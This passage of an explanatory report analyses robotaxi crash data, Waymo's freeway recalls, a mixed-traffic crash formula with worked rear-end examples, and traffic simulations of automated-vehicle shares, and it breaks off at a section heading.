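Empty cars are a more serious problem. A human-driven car always has someone in it, but a robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody aboard to be hurt. In the IIHS sample, 31 of Waymo's 64 driverless crashes involved an empty car. Jang, using crashes from more than one company, found that somebody was injured in 14% of crashes with an empty automated vehicle and 44% of those with an occupied one, compared with 66% for human drivers. Empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of the overall gap in severity.

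Crash severity is separate from crash frequency, so it does not follow that 42% of Waymo's safety advantage is an illusion. If all the vehicles in Jang's sample had been occupied, and injuries had been as common as in the occupied ones, there would have been about 56% more injury crashes. Applying that increase to Waymo's total would shrink its reduction in injury crashes from 82% to about 72%. Waymo points out that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag opened were also down by 82%.

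Insurance claims provide a check that relies less on crash narratives. In a study of about 25 million miles by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers, and bodily injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These are liability claims, so they mostly leave out crashes that were the other driver's fault. That may be why the reductions are larger than the 68% IIHS found for all reportable crashes.

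### One company on mostly slow streets

Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The limit was unknown for almost a quarter of the human crashes, but the difference is still large. If Waymo's cars also do more of their driving on slow streets, that would make their injuries less frequent and less severe. Nobody can calculate crash rates by speed limit, because neither Waymo nor the federal government publishes the mileage driven at each limit.

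Waymo's results may not apply to other companies either. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had 41 driverless crashes that IIHS judged reportable or possibly reportable, but it did not publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Crashes in which one vehicle hits the side of another made up 29% of Cruise's total and 17% of Waymo's. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

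### The freeway ban and the recalls

All the crash rates above exclude freeways, where Waymo has had more trouble. In June 2026, it recalled 3,871 vehicles after some drove into construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. Such recalls usually involve new software or a restriction on where the cars may go. Waymo later resumed freeway driving.

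The problem came back on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard" to public safety (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets.

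Waymo issued two more recalls later that month, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that one followed eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo said that none of these incidents had caused a collision or an injury. At the end of November, its only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

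The other recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions and then crashed after something briefly blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had updated the software before it filed the recall. In the same month, NHTSA began examining whether an earlier update had failed to stop the cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, because most of the violations came after that update.

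None of this contradicts the low crash rates on city streets. But a crash count would not include the freeway incidents, because nobody was hit, even though the cars had driven into places where people may be working on foot. We can't tell whether Waymo's cars do this more often than human drivers without its freeway mileage and a matching count for human drivers.

Streetsblog NYC's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) makes a similar objection to the IIHS study, which counts collisions but not cars that stop in bike lanes, pass school buses or block emergency vehicles. This is a fair criticism if the question is system safety, because a delayed ambulance can lead to a death that doesn't appear in crash records.

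### Crashes that never touch the robotaxi

The records also leave out most crashes between other vehicles. Waymo excludes any crash in which nothing touched its car, even if somebody alleges that the car helped to cause it. This keeps the comparison fair, because police records leave out untouched vehicles too. But the exclusion also removes crashes like the one described earlier, in which one SUV hit another behind a waiting Waymo car in San Francisco.

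In the IIHS comparison, such a crash would count against the human drivers, because the police would record only the two SUVs. If a robotaxi helped prevent a crash between two other drivers, there would be no record of it.

Waymo's cars drove about one in every 4,400 miles in the IIHS sample. With so few miles, any effect they had on human drivers could not have noticeably changed the human crash rate, so it does not undermine the 68% figure. But the study therefore covers robotaxis only while they were rare. Most of the human drivers in the sample would seldom have followed one, and they may behave differently once they meet them every day.

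No published study appears to have estimated how robotaxis affect crashes among other road users across a city. Even their effect on nearby drivers has received little attention. *Graph-Regularized Synthetic Control for Stable Counterfactual Estimation under Donor Redundancy* (2026) says it is "largely unexplored" whether the mere presence of an automated vehicle changes how the drivers around it follow one another.

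Critics cite citywide totals instead. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* (2026) reports that traffic injuries in San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, and deaths from 26 to 27. The article calls the rise in injuries 2.6%, but it is 0.4%. In Phoenix, pedestrian deaths rose from 80 in 2019 to 109 in 2023.

These totals show that robotaxis have not transformed safety in either city, but not whether the cars helped or harmed anyone else. Chance alone could easily move a count of 2,900 injuries by 100 in either direction, and the article does not compare these cities with similar ones that lacked robotaxis. Excluding freeways, Waymo's driverless cars drove only about 0.03% as far as people did in Phoenix in 2023, so they could hardly have caused a 36% rise in pedestrian deaths or been expected to prevent it.

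Streetsblog NYC also argues that robotaxis may add to traffic by taking passengers from public transport. Waymo replies that its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80% before it caused a net rise in crashes. This is the wrong test, because the net effect depends on how many of the robotaxis' own miles replace human driving, which Waymo's crash data do not measure.

Robotaxis reach different districts at different times, so researchers could study spillovers properly by comparing all crashes in a district before and after the cars arrived with those in similar districts that didn't have them yet. They would need each company's mileage by month and location. Teoh and colleagues recommend that every operator report these figures, separately for driverless and supervised driving.

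## How much of the benefit reaches the whole road, and what could cancel it?

Until someone runs such a study, we can only calculate what Waymo's crash rates imply for the safety of a whole road. If vehicles like Waymo's did a tenth of the driving, rear-end crashes would fall by roughly 13%, slightly more than the vehicles' share of the traffic. This gain would be cancelled if rear-end crashes among the remaining human drivers rose by about 16%, or if robotaxis added enough driving that replaced no human driving.

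### A formula for total crashes

Let *p* be the automated share of miles, from 0 to 1. Suppose that vehicles meet at random, that everyone uses the same roads, and that the total number of miles stays fixed. Then

crashes per mile = s_h(1 − p) + s_a·p + c_hh(1 − p)² + 2c_ha·p(1 − p) + c_aa·p²

The first two terms cover crashes that involve only one vehicle, such as a car that hits a tree or a pedestrian. The rate is s_h per mile of human driving and s_a per mile of automated driving.

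The other terms cover crashes between two vehicles. Pairs of human drivers make up a share (1 − p)² of all pairs, pairs of automated vehicles make up p², and mixed pairs make up the remaining 2p(1 − p). Their crash rates are c_hh, c_aa and c_ha, respectively. The share of mixed pairs has a factor of 2 because the human driver can be behind or in front, and c_ha is the average of the two cases.

Di, Chen and Talley (2019), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, weight the three kinds of pair in the same way and add them to get a total crash rate. They also multiply each crash probability by a severity, which is necessary to measure harm rather than just count crashes. The formula above counts a scraped bumper and a fatal collision equally, and it leaves out crashes with three or more vehicles, which account for about 16% of human involvements in the IIHS data.

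If people change how they drive in response to automated vehicles, the human terms are no longer constant. Drivers who grow careless around robotaxis raise c_ha, and those who grow careless around everyone also raise s_h and c_hh. General carelessness would do far more damage at first, because when automated vehicles make up 10% of traffic, about 81% of pairs still consist of two human drivers.

### When the first automated vehicles reduce crashes

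When *p* is very small, p² is negligible and the formula simplifies to

crashes per mile ≈ s_h + c_hh − p × [(s_h + 2c_hh) − (s_a + 2c_ha)]

The first part is the crash rate before any automated vehicles arrive. If people do not adapt, the total falls whenever the bracket is positive, so the condition is

s_a + 2c_ha < s_h + 2c_hh

Both sides are involvement rates, which count crashes regardless of who is to blame. The left side is the rate for a lone automated vehicle among human drivers. The right side is the rate for a human driver, with c_hh doubled because each two-vehicle crash involves two drivers. So an automated vehicle that people hit unusually often can still make the road safer, as long as it is in fewer crashes overall than the driver it replaces.

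Waymo's cars easily meet this condition. Teoh and colleagues found that they had 0.08 one-vehicle and 1.02 two-vehicle crash involvements per million miles, or 1.10 together. Human drivers had 0.54 and 2.82, or 3.36 together.

Adaptation makes the condition harder to meet. Suppose each percentage point of automated share raises the crash rates s_h and c_hh by *k* per cent. The first automated vehicles then reduce total crashes only if

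k < [(s_h + 2c_hh) − (s_a + 2c_ha)] ÷ (s_h + c_hh)

With the IIHS rates, that is 2.26 divided by 1.95 (0.54 plus half of 2.82), or about 1.2. A 1% automated share would therefore bring no net safety benefit if it made crashes among everyone else 1.2% more frequent. A change that small would be very hard to detect in one city's crash records.

### A worked example with rear-end crashes

The calculation below is an illustration, not a forecast. It uses the IIHS rates for two-vehicle rear-end crashes.

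| Striking vehicle | Struck vehicle | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 0.43 |
| Human | Automated | 0.26 |
| Automated | Human | 0.04 |
| Automated | Automated | 0 (assumed) |

The two mixed rates add up to 0.30, which is 2c_ha. At a share of 10%, the total is

0.43 × 0.9² + 0.30 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.348 + 0.027 = 0.375

This is 13% below the original 0.43. Assuming that automated vehicles never hit each other makes little difference, because only 1% of pairs consist of two automated vehicles. If they hit each other as often as human drivers do, the fall would still be 12%. Such collisions do occasionally happen, and Teoh and colleagues mention two minor sideswipes between Cruise cars in 2023.

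Crashes between two vehicles can fall by more than the automated share of vehicles, because replacing 10% of vehicles puts an automated vehicle in 19% of pairs. If automated vehicles were never involved in rear-end crashes, those crashes would fall by 19%. If they never hit anyone but people still hit them at the ordinary rate, the fall would be 10%. Single-vehicle crashes, like any harm that needs only one failure, cannot fall by more than the automated share unless people change their behaviour.

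So the extra 3 points depend on people hitting Waymo's cars less often than each other's, which is the less certain of the two IIHS findings. If the rate were at the upper limit of its confidence interval, 0.44, people would hit automated vehicles about as often as any other car, and rear-end crashes would fall by 9%.

Human drivers get some of the safety benefit too. When 10% of vehicles are automated, a human driver's chance of being hit from behind falls by 9%, because one in ten of the vehicles behind is automated and rarely hits anything. Their chance of hitting the vehicle in front falls by 4% on the best estimate, but does not fall at all at the upper limit.

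### How much worse human driving would have to get

Crashes between human drivers would have to rise 16%, from 0.348 to 0.403 per million miles of total traffic, to cancel the gain at a 10% automated share. The increase needed depends on that share and on how often people hit automated vehicles.

| Automated share | Fall in rear-end crashes | Rise among human drivers that cancels it | Fall at the upper limit | Rise that cancels it at the upper limit |
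|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 6% | 7% | 4% | 5% |
| 10% | 13% | 16% | 9% | 11% |
| 25% | 31% | 55% | 23% | 41% |

A large gain at 25% is therefore hard to cancel, but even a small reaction from people could cancel the gain at 1%. This would matter if people react strongly to the first few robotaxis and then get used to them.

The benefit should not be reduced further because people follow robotaxis too closely or robotaxis brake too hard. IIHS's 13 rear-end crashes involved people driving behind Waymo cars on real roads, so the 0.26 already includes any effect of either behavior. Jang looked for signs that abrupt braking leads to more of these crashes and found none. Automated vehicles were stationary at impact in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven vehicles. This is fairly weak evidence, since a car hit while braking hard may still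 be moving.

The 0.26 could change as drivers get more used to robotaxis. The bigger unknown is the 0.43, which IIHS measured while robotaxis were still rare. A later section covers the changes that researchers have measured.

One type of vehicle can affect crashes between others. Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Chu found in *The Accident Externality from Trucking* that each additional heavy truck raised the risk of collisions between cars at an even higher rate than it raised the risk of truck crashes. They attribute 2% of all car-on-car collisions to trucks. A robotaxi is much smaller than a truck and may have no such effect, but the finding shows why c_hh might not stay constant.

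Di and colleagues cite an earlier model of rear-end crashes by Chatterjee and Davis, in which human drivers react more slowly and follow more closely as the share of automated vehicles grows. This offsets part of the expected safety gain. In Di and colleagues' own model, human drivers take less care around automated vehicles until the share reaches about 70%, but total crashes still fall as the share grows.

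But that model cannot rule out the most harmful possibility, that drivers who get into the habit of tailgating robotaxis start to tailgate everyone. Its drivers choose a separate level of care for each kind of encounter, and their care towards other human drivers stays constant whatever the share of automated cars. The 70% is also not an estimate for any real road, because Di and colleagues chose some of the cost figures to give the model a single solution.

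### If vehicles do not meet at random

Robotaxis tend to cluster where passengers are. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) concludes that the share of automated vehicles alone cannot describe mixed traffic, because clustering determines which vehicles are next to each other. That study is about traffic flow, but the point applies to crashes too.

Suppose half the traffic in a city centre is automated and none is elsewhere, and the centre has a fifth of the city's traffic. The citywide share is still 10%, but rear-end crashes fall by 11.5% instead of 13%. If automated vehicles had roads entirely to themselves, the fall would be 10%. Clustering makes the fall smaller here because human drivers benefit from having a robotaxi nearby, and separation removes that benefit. If people hit robotaxis at the upper-limit rate, separation would help slightly, with crashes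 falling by 10% instead of 9%.

Separation might also change how companies design their vehicles. In Di and colleagues' model, giving automated vehicles their own lanes leads to more crashes than mixed traffic does until they make up about 60% of traffic, because the manufacturer fits cheaper sensors once it no longer has to worry about human drivers. This result depends on the model's assumptions about costs, but it is a reason not to treat the automated vehicles' own crash rates as fixed either.

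### If the roads and hours differ

The 0.43 figure is an average for all human driving on surface streets in the four urban areas, while Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving in dense districts and late at night. In Waymo's own study, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, human drivers with the same mix of places and hours would have 1.41 to 1.71 times the average crash rate. If rear-end crashes followed the same pattern, the gain at a 10% share would be about 15% where and when the cars now operate. The multipliers are for crashes with an injury or an opened airbag, so they are only a rough guide to all rear-end crashes.

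The gain could also be smaller on freeways, which the IIHS rates exclude. Nobody knows whether people would hit automated vehicles at the same rate on faster roads, where a following driver has less time to react to a stop.

### Extra and empty miles

The formula assumes that each automated mile replaces one human mile, but robotaxis drive many miles without a passenger. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, analysed 86 million miles that Waymo reported to California's utilities regulator between August 2023 and December 2025. The cars carried a passenger for about 54% of those miles. That share was 36% in the first month and levelled off at 55% to 57% from mid-2025.

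If each passenger would otherwise have driven the same trip in their own car, 100 human miles would become about 179 robotaxi miles at 56% occupancy. An extra car on the same roads creates extra encounters, so total crashes depend on how many human miles each robotaxi mile replaces. If that number is *r*, the first robotaxis reduce crashes only if

r > (s_a + 2c_ha) ÷ (s_h + 2c_hh)

With the IIHS rates, the right side is 1.10 divided by 3.36, or 0.33. A robotaxi that crashes a third as often as a human driver therefore has to replace at least a third of a mile of human driving for every mile it drives. If it carries passengers for 56% of its miles, nearly 60% of those passenger miles would have to replace human driving.

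The next table returns to rear-end crashes and assumes that people give up a tenth of their driving.

| What passengers would otherwise have done | Robotaxi miles per human mile replaced | Change in rear-end crashes | Change at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken a human-driven taxi with as many empty miles | 1.0 | −13% | −9% |
| Driven their own cars | 1.8 | −8% | −1% |
| Driven their own cars for half the miles, and added no car to the road for the rest | 3.6 | +3% | +17% |

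The first row may be close to the truth for passengers who switch from Uber or Lyft, because total mileage barely changes when a robotaxi replaces an ordinary ride-hailing car. Streetsblog SF (2026) reports that both kinds of service run almost half their miles without passengers, and argues that robotaxi companies ought to avoid empty driving because they control whole fleets.

The last row is more plausible than it may look. 48 Hills, a San Francisco news site, quotes a California study that tracked the trips of 9,600 people. More than half of their ride-hailing trips replaced public transport, walking, cycling or carpooling, or created new vehicle miles. But the study counted trips rather than miles, and carpools also put cars on the road, so the effect on mileage may be smaller.

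Extra driving also raises costs for people outside the car. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic (2006) estimated in *The Accident Externality from Driving* that a typical additional driver in California raised other drivers' total insurance costs by $1,725 to $3,239 a year. A robotaxi with a lower crash rate would presumably add less to these costs per mile, but it drives several times as many miles as a private car.

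Ride-hailing is a discouraging precedent for robotaxis. *The Cost of Convenience* links its arrival in cities to more driving on main roads and more traffic deaths, with the added deaths costing an estimated $5.3 billion to $13.2 billion a year. The effects were larger in cities where more people had used public transport or carpools. Those cars had human drivers, so the same extra mileage in robotaxis should cause fewer crashes.

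Teoh and colleagues warn that more robotaxi traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit of exposing fewer people to injury. California's public data can't show how close Waymo is to that point, because the company reports when its cars are empty but not how its passengers would otherwise have travelled.

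## What do traffic simulations predict as the automated share rises?

Unlike the calculations so far, traffic simulations do not have to assume that each kind of encounter keeps the crash rate it had while robotaxis were rare. Researchers give each simulated vehicle rules for following, braking and changing lanes, send thousands of vehicles along a model of a real road, and count the near misses. They can set the automated share to 50% or 90%, shares that no real road has reached.

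Most of these simulations predict fewer conflicts once nearly every vehicle is automated, although the predicted fall ranges from about 25% to more than 90%. Results are less consistent at low and middle shares, where some simulations show more conflicts than in purely human traffic. The simulations also tend to keep human drivers' habits the same at every share.

### How researchers build a mixed-traffic simulation

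*Evaluating the Safety Impact of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles on Motorways* (Papadoulis, Quddus and Imprialou, 2019) simulated part of the M1 in England using VISSIM, a commercial traffic simulator. It traced the three-lane road and its slip roads from an aerial photograph and took demand (how many vehicles enter and when) from sensors under the real road. Because demand differs between weekdays, it used a separate model for each one.

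Each type of vehicle needs its own driving rules. For human drivers, Papadoulis and colleagues used the Wiedemann model, in which a driver is always in one of four states: driving freely, approaching another vehicle, following it or braking. They wrote their own program for the automated vehicles, which follow each other 0.6 seconds apart but leave a longer gap behind human drivers.

The M1 simulation also includes a rule for changing lanes. An automated vehicle behind a human driver looks for another automated vehicle up to 200 metres ahead in the next lane. If there is a gap of 0.6 seconds in front and behind, it moves across and joins that vehicle. The automated vehicles therefore gather into platoons, or closely spaced lines, some more than 15 vehicles long.

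Before adding automated vehicles, the researchers adjusted the simulated human traffic until its flows and travel times matched those on the real road. They also compared the simulated times to collision with those recorded by a radar-equipped car during 156 minutes of driving on the M1. They kept back half of the recorded data as a check. They could not do the same for the automated vehicles because they had no data on how such vehicles behave.

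They then ran the model at automated shares of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, with 15 runs for each combination of share and weekday. FHWA's conflict software searched the vehicle paths for conflicts using its default thresholds of 1.5 seconds for time to collision and 5 seconds for post-encroachment time, which is the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it. Varying the time-to-collision threshold from 1 to 3 seconds made little difference to the percentage results.

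### The Intelligent Driver Model

The Wiedemann model has many settings, but another common rule for following the car in front fits on two lines. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used this rule, the Intelligent Driver Model, to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It calculates a vehicle's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and the closing speed:

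acceleration = a × [1 − (v ÷ v₀)^δ − (D ÷ d)²]

D = d₀ + vT + (v × Δv) ÷ (2√(ab))

| Symbol | Meaning | Typical value |
|---|---|---|
| v | The vehicle's own speed | Changes at every step |
| Δv | Closing speed: own speed minus the speed of the vehicle in front | Changes at every step |
| d | Actual gap, bumper to bumper | Changes at every step |
| D | Gap the driver wants at this moment | Calculated at every step |
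| v₀ | Speed the driver would choose on an empty road | 33.3 metres per second (120 km/h) |
| d₀ | Gap in standing traffic | 2 metres |
| T | Time gap the driver wants to keep | 1.6 seconds |
| a | Maximum acceleration | 0.73 metres per second squared |
| b | Comfortable braking | 1.67 metres per second squared |
| δ | How sharply acceleration fades near the chosen speed | 4 |

The first two terms in the square brackets make the vehicle speed up until it reaches v₀. The last term makes it brake, and grows quickly when the actual gap is smaller than the desired one.

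Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres behind one travelling at 18. The closing speed is 2 metres per second, so the desired gap is 2 + 32 + 18.1 = 52.1 metres. The acceleration is then

0.73 × [1 − 0.13 − (52.1 ÷ 30)²] = −1.57 metres per second squared

So the car brakes at close to the comfortable rate. If each simulation step lasts a tenth of a second, the car's speed at the next step is 19.84 metres per second and the gap is 29.8 metres. The computer then repeats the calculation for every car.

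A researcher can turn this human driver into a crude automated vehicle by changing only T. With T set to 0.6 seconds, as on the simulated M1, the desired gap is only 32.1 metres and the car brakes at 0.20 metres per second squared. Much of the disagreement between simulations comes from choices like this one.

The simulated driver also has no reaction time. It responds to the current gap and speed, so a crash caused by a slow reaction, like the one in the earlier example, cannot happen. In an emergency, it brakes harder than the situation requires until the danger has passed. Treiber and colleagues call the model collision-free and consider this an advantage, which is true for studying jams.

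### How far conflicts fall

Over the five weekdays on the M1, conflicts fell by 37% at an automated share of 25% and by 93% at 100%. At the lower share, the reduction ranged from 12% on Wednesday to 47% on Friday, when traffic was heaviest.

Nearly all of this fall comes from having fewer pairs of human drivers. At an automated share of 25%, only about 5% of conflicts involved an automated vehicle. The table below compares conflicts between human drivers with the share of all pairs that would be two human drivers if vehicles mixed at random.

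| Automated share | Total conflicts, compared with human-only traffic | Conflicts between human drivers, compared with human-only traffic | Human pairs if vehicles mix at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 63% | 60% | 56% |
| 50% | 30% | 26% | 25% |
| 75% | 11% | 7% | 6% |

The last two columns nearly match, so the formula in the previous section would have given almost the same answer if it assumed that automated vehicles hardly ever have conflicts. Some of the match may be luck, since the automated vehicles on the M1 seek each other out. But the match suggests that the result depends mainly on assuming that the automated vehicles drive almost perfectly and that people go on driving as before.

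On the simulated M1, the average Monday trip also took 20% longer at full automation because long platoons formed behind slow lead vehicles. The slower traffic may account for some of the safety gain.

Other simulations predict smaller benefits. US DOT's *Simulation Study on Automated Vehicles in Munich, Germany* (2025) summarises a model of city streets in which full automation cut conflicts by only about 25%. Travel times rose by around 10% at automated shares of 20% to 40%, then returned to about their original level. *Crash Risk Assessment in a Mixed Traffic Environment* (Rajia, Naka and colleagues, 2025) calibrated its simulated vehicles on recordings of real automated cars from Lyft and Waymo. At a 75% share, it reports two reductions in crash risk, 33.8% and 66.3%, both well below the 89% fall in conflicts on the M1. Crash risk and conflicts are different measures, but vehicles modelled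 on real ones may bring a smaller benefit than ideal ones.

### Partly automated cars and the middle of the transition

Oikonomou (2026), in *Multilevel crash risk assessment under autonomous vehicle integration*, simulated the morning rush hour in central Athens with 15 mixes of vehicles. The 47-kilometre network carried about 21,000 trips, nearly a third of them by motorbike. The thesis estimates the crash risk of each conflict instead of counting all conflicts equally.

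A larger share of Level 4 and 5 vehicles steadily lowered the risk, while a larger share of Level 2 and 3 vehicles raised it slightly. Oikonomou attributes the increase in risk to more varied behaviour in the traffic. Both effects were much smaller than those of road conditions such as traffic density, queues and the type of junction control.

Oikonomou also mapped where conflicts clustered. These hotspots became more likely in the early and middle stages of automation and much less likely once highly automated vehicles dominated. Conflicts between a human driver and an automated vehicle were the most likely to fall in a hotspot. However, the early mixes include many partly automated cars, so the result does not show that a city adding only robotaxis would see the same rise in hotspots.

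In *Driving Automation Systems Penetration and Traffic Safety*, Antonakaki, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) simulated traffic in Madrid's Villaverde district, raising the share of fully automated vehicles in steps of ten percentage points. Conflicts were most numerous when that share was 40% or 100%. Rear-end conflicts increased with the automated share, while lane-change and crossing conflicts decreased.

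The article attributes the extra rear-end conflicts partly to automated vehicles driving cautiously and surprising the people behind them. But the researchers gave cautious settings only to the automated lorries, and assertive ones to the automated cars. Short gaps, which the article also mentions, seem a more likely cause. The discussion section also says conflicts fall at an automated share of around 40%, although the results show one of the two peaks there.

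The peak at 100% is also doubtful because the reported conflicts seem inconsistent with the study's counting rule. Antonakaki and colleagues counted a conflict involving an automated vehicle only if the time to collision fell below 0.5 seconds, because such vehicles react faster. Yet they report that most conflicts at full automation had times to collision between 0.9 and 1.3 seconds. These should not have been counted unless they involved vehicles to which the stricter limit did not apply, such as buses.

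Antonakaki and colleagues cite earlier simulations of other European cities in which rear-end collisions increased, particularly at low automated shares. Crash records for Waymo's cars have not shown such an increase so far. The simulated increase at low shares therefore probably reflects the behavior of the simulated vehicles more than that of Waymo's.

### Near misses per human driver

Total conflicts can fall while the people still driving face more danger. Sinha, Chand and colleagues looked for this on a simulated ring road in Geelong, Australia, in *Crash Severity and Rate Evaluation of Conventional Vehicles in Mixed Fleets* (2020). They counted only conflicts in which a human driver was following another vehicle, then divided by the number of human-driven vehicles. They call the result a crash rate, but it mostly measures near misses.

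This rate fell until the automated share reached 60%, then rose until human drivers had almost disappeared. Conflicts in which a human driver followed another human became less common throughout, but those in which a human followed an automated vehicle became more common. Near misses were also closer when 90% of vehicles were automated than in human-only traffic. When simulated vehicles collided, the difference in their speeds tended to be smaller.

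Sinha and colleagues suggest that the rate per human driver has a turning point at 60% because human drivers cannot adapt to such orderly traffic. That cannot be the whole explanation, because their simulated drivers follow fixed rules and never adapt. A change in the mix of vehicles cannot explain it alone either, because the rate would follow a straight line if each kind of encounter carried a constant risk and vehicles mixed at random.

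So the encounters themselves must have become riskier at high shares, perhaps because tightly packed automated vehicles left human drivers less room to merge. Chance may also have contributed, since there were only three runs at each share.

The rise is also less of a concern for the road as a whole, because the number of human-driven vehicles falls by three-quarters as the automated share grows from 60% to 90%. The rate per human driver would have to more than quadruple for the total number of these conflicts to increase. But a higher rate still raises a question of fairness, because the last people to buy an automated car could face more risk per trip than those who switched shortly before them.

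### Why the predictions differ

The gap between vehicles is probably the most important assumption. Papadoulis and colleagues set the gap between automated vehicles at 0.6 seconds, in line with other simulations at the time. But Rajia and colleagues found that the real automated cars in the Lyft and Waymo data usually left larger gaps than human drivers. Simulations with short gaps therefore describe vehicles that companies may build one day rather than the robotaxis now on the road.

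Short gaps also look safer in these results than they are. A steady platoon produces no conflicts, because its vehicles all travel at the same speed. The danger appears only if a vehicle fails to respond when the one in front brakes. The M1 simulation left out such failures, along with every other hardware or automation fault. *Simulating and modelling the safety impact of connected and autonomous vehicles*, by Papadoulis, Imprialou and colleagues, later added sensor errors and platoons of different sizes.

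Communication matters for the same reason. The simulated vehicles on the M1 could identify one another and had exact data on the speed and acceleration of those nearby. Without this they could not have formed platoons. At a 75% automated share, those platoons largely confined human drivers to separate lanes. An automated vehicle that cannot identify other automated vehicles would always have to leave a gap suited to a human driver.

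Road layout can change the predicted safety effect even when the automated vehicles stay the same. *A safety assessment of mixed fleets with Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Virdi, Grzybowska and colleagues, 2019) compared four types of junction at a 90% automated share.

| Type of junction | Change in conflicts at a 90% share |
|---|---|
| Traffic signals | −48% |
| Diverging diamond interchange, where the two directions briefly swap sides | −81% |
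| Roundabout | −98% |
| Priority junction, where one road gives way | −100% |

Sinha and colleagues used the same program for their automated vehicles on the Geelong ring road, so the researchers' own software did not by itself determine the shape of the curve. In *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), automated vehicles learned by trial and error to manage traffic at junctions without signals. Collisions were generally less common when the network had fewer vehicles, fewer of these junctions, or no left turns.

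Finally, researchers disagree about which conflicts to count. In the Madrid simulation, an automated vehicle could come three times as close, in seconds, as in the M1 simulation before the software recorded a conflict. A lower threshold is reasonable for a vehicle that reacts faster, but it guarantees some fall in conflicts as the automated share rises, even if the vehicles drive exactly as people do. Keeping the human threshold may overstate the danger. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding every conflict in which the following vehicle was automated, but that leaves out much of the benefit.

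### When a separate lane begins to pay

Some researchers propose giving automated vehicles their own motorway lane. *The impact of a dedicated lane for connected and automated vehicles* (Razmi Rad, Farah and colleagues, 2022) cites studies suggesting that this is worthwhile only once about 30% to 50% of vehicles are automated.

The reason is mostly congestion. If 10% of the vehicles on a three-lane motorway were automated, the dedicated lane would carry 10% of the traffic, and each of the other two would carry 45% instead of a third. The lanes carry equal traffic only when a third of the vehicles are automated. If automated vehicles can drive closer together, the dedicated lane reaches capacity only at an even higher share.

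The share at which a separate lane improves safety could be quite different. It was about 60% in the model by Di and colleagues. The rear-end formula gives no threshold, because whether separation helps depends on how often people hit automated vehicles, not on the automated share.

The crash rates in that formula come from city streets. On a motorway, a dedicated lane does not separate the groups completely, because vehicles still have to enter and leave it, and where they do so may affect safety. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) tested four layouts on 63 people in a driving simulator. Drivers had 1.5 rear-end conflicts per 100 kilometres with the longest dedicated lane, and 4.9 when the lane coincided with the stretch where vehicles joining and leaving the motorway cross paths. The difference is large but uncertain, because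 an overall comparison of the four layouts found no significant difference.

A dedicated lane for automated vehicles may also affect drivers in the next lane. Razmi Rad and colleagues found that these drivers followed the car in front more closely, a drawback that would not appear in a simulation where human drivers follow fixed rules.

### Do simulated conflicts predict real crashes?

Oikonomou checked the Athens simulation against real crashes on 122 roads by sorting the roads into a high-risk and a low-risk group. The simulated and recorded risks matched well, with a classification accuracy of 87.7%. This shows that the simulation can identify which roads are dangerous today, but it does not test the predicted effect of replacing half the vehicles with automated ones.

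In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) got worse results on a harder test, which was to predict the number of crashes at five junctions with traffic signals in Leeds. They simulated an hour of human traffic five times at each junction and used the closest near misses to estimate how often the time to collision would reach zero.

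Every prediction from the Wiedemann model at its default settings was either zero or statistically invalid, and the Intelligent Driver Model did no better. Earlier researchers got useful predictions from the Wiedemann model only after fitting it to recordings of traffic at the same junctions. No such recordings exist for a road that hasn't been built yet, or for one with a 50% automated share.

Liu and colleagues also tried a machine-learning model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic from 19 countries. Crash predictions based on its near misses were plausible at all five junctions when the researchers averaged the separate runs, and at three when they pooled the data. The test was not very demanding, because the junctions had only 17 recorded crashes in total over three years. At the quietest junction, any prediction from 0.01 to 1.86 crashes a year would have counted as plausible.

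The crashes the learned model itself produced were useless for estimating real crash rates. At one junction, they implied 47,304 crashes a year, when the real figure was fewer than three. Crashes are so rare in the training data that the model had little chance to learn how people cause them.

This is a serious gap for mixed traffic, because many real crashes happen when someone isn't paying attention. A simulated driver who never looks at a phone makes human traffic seem safer than it is, so the simulation understates the benefit of replacing that driver with a robotaxi. But an always-attentive driver is also less likely to hit a robotaxi that stops suddenly, so the simulation understates that risk too. These errors work in opposite directions, and we can't tell from a conflict count which is larger.

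### Human drivers who never change

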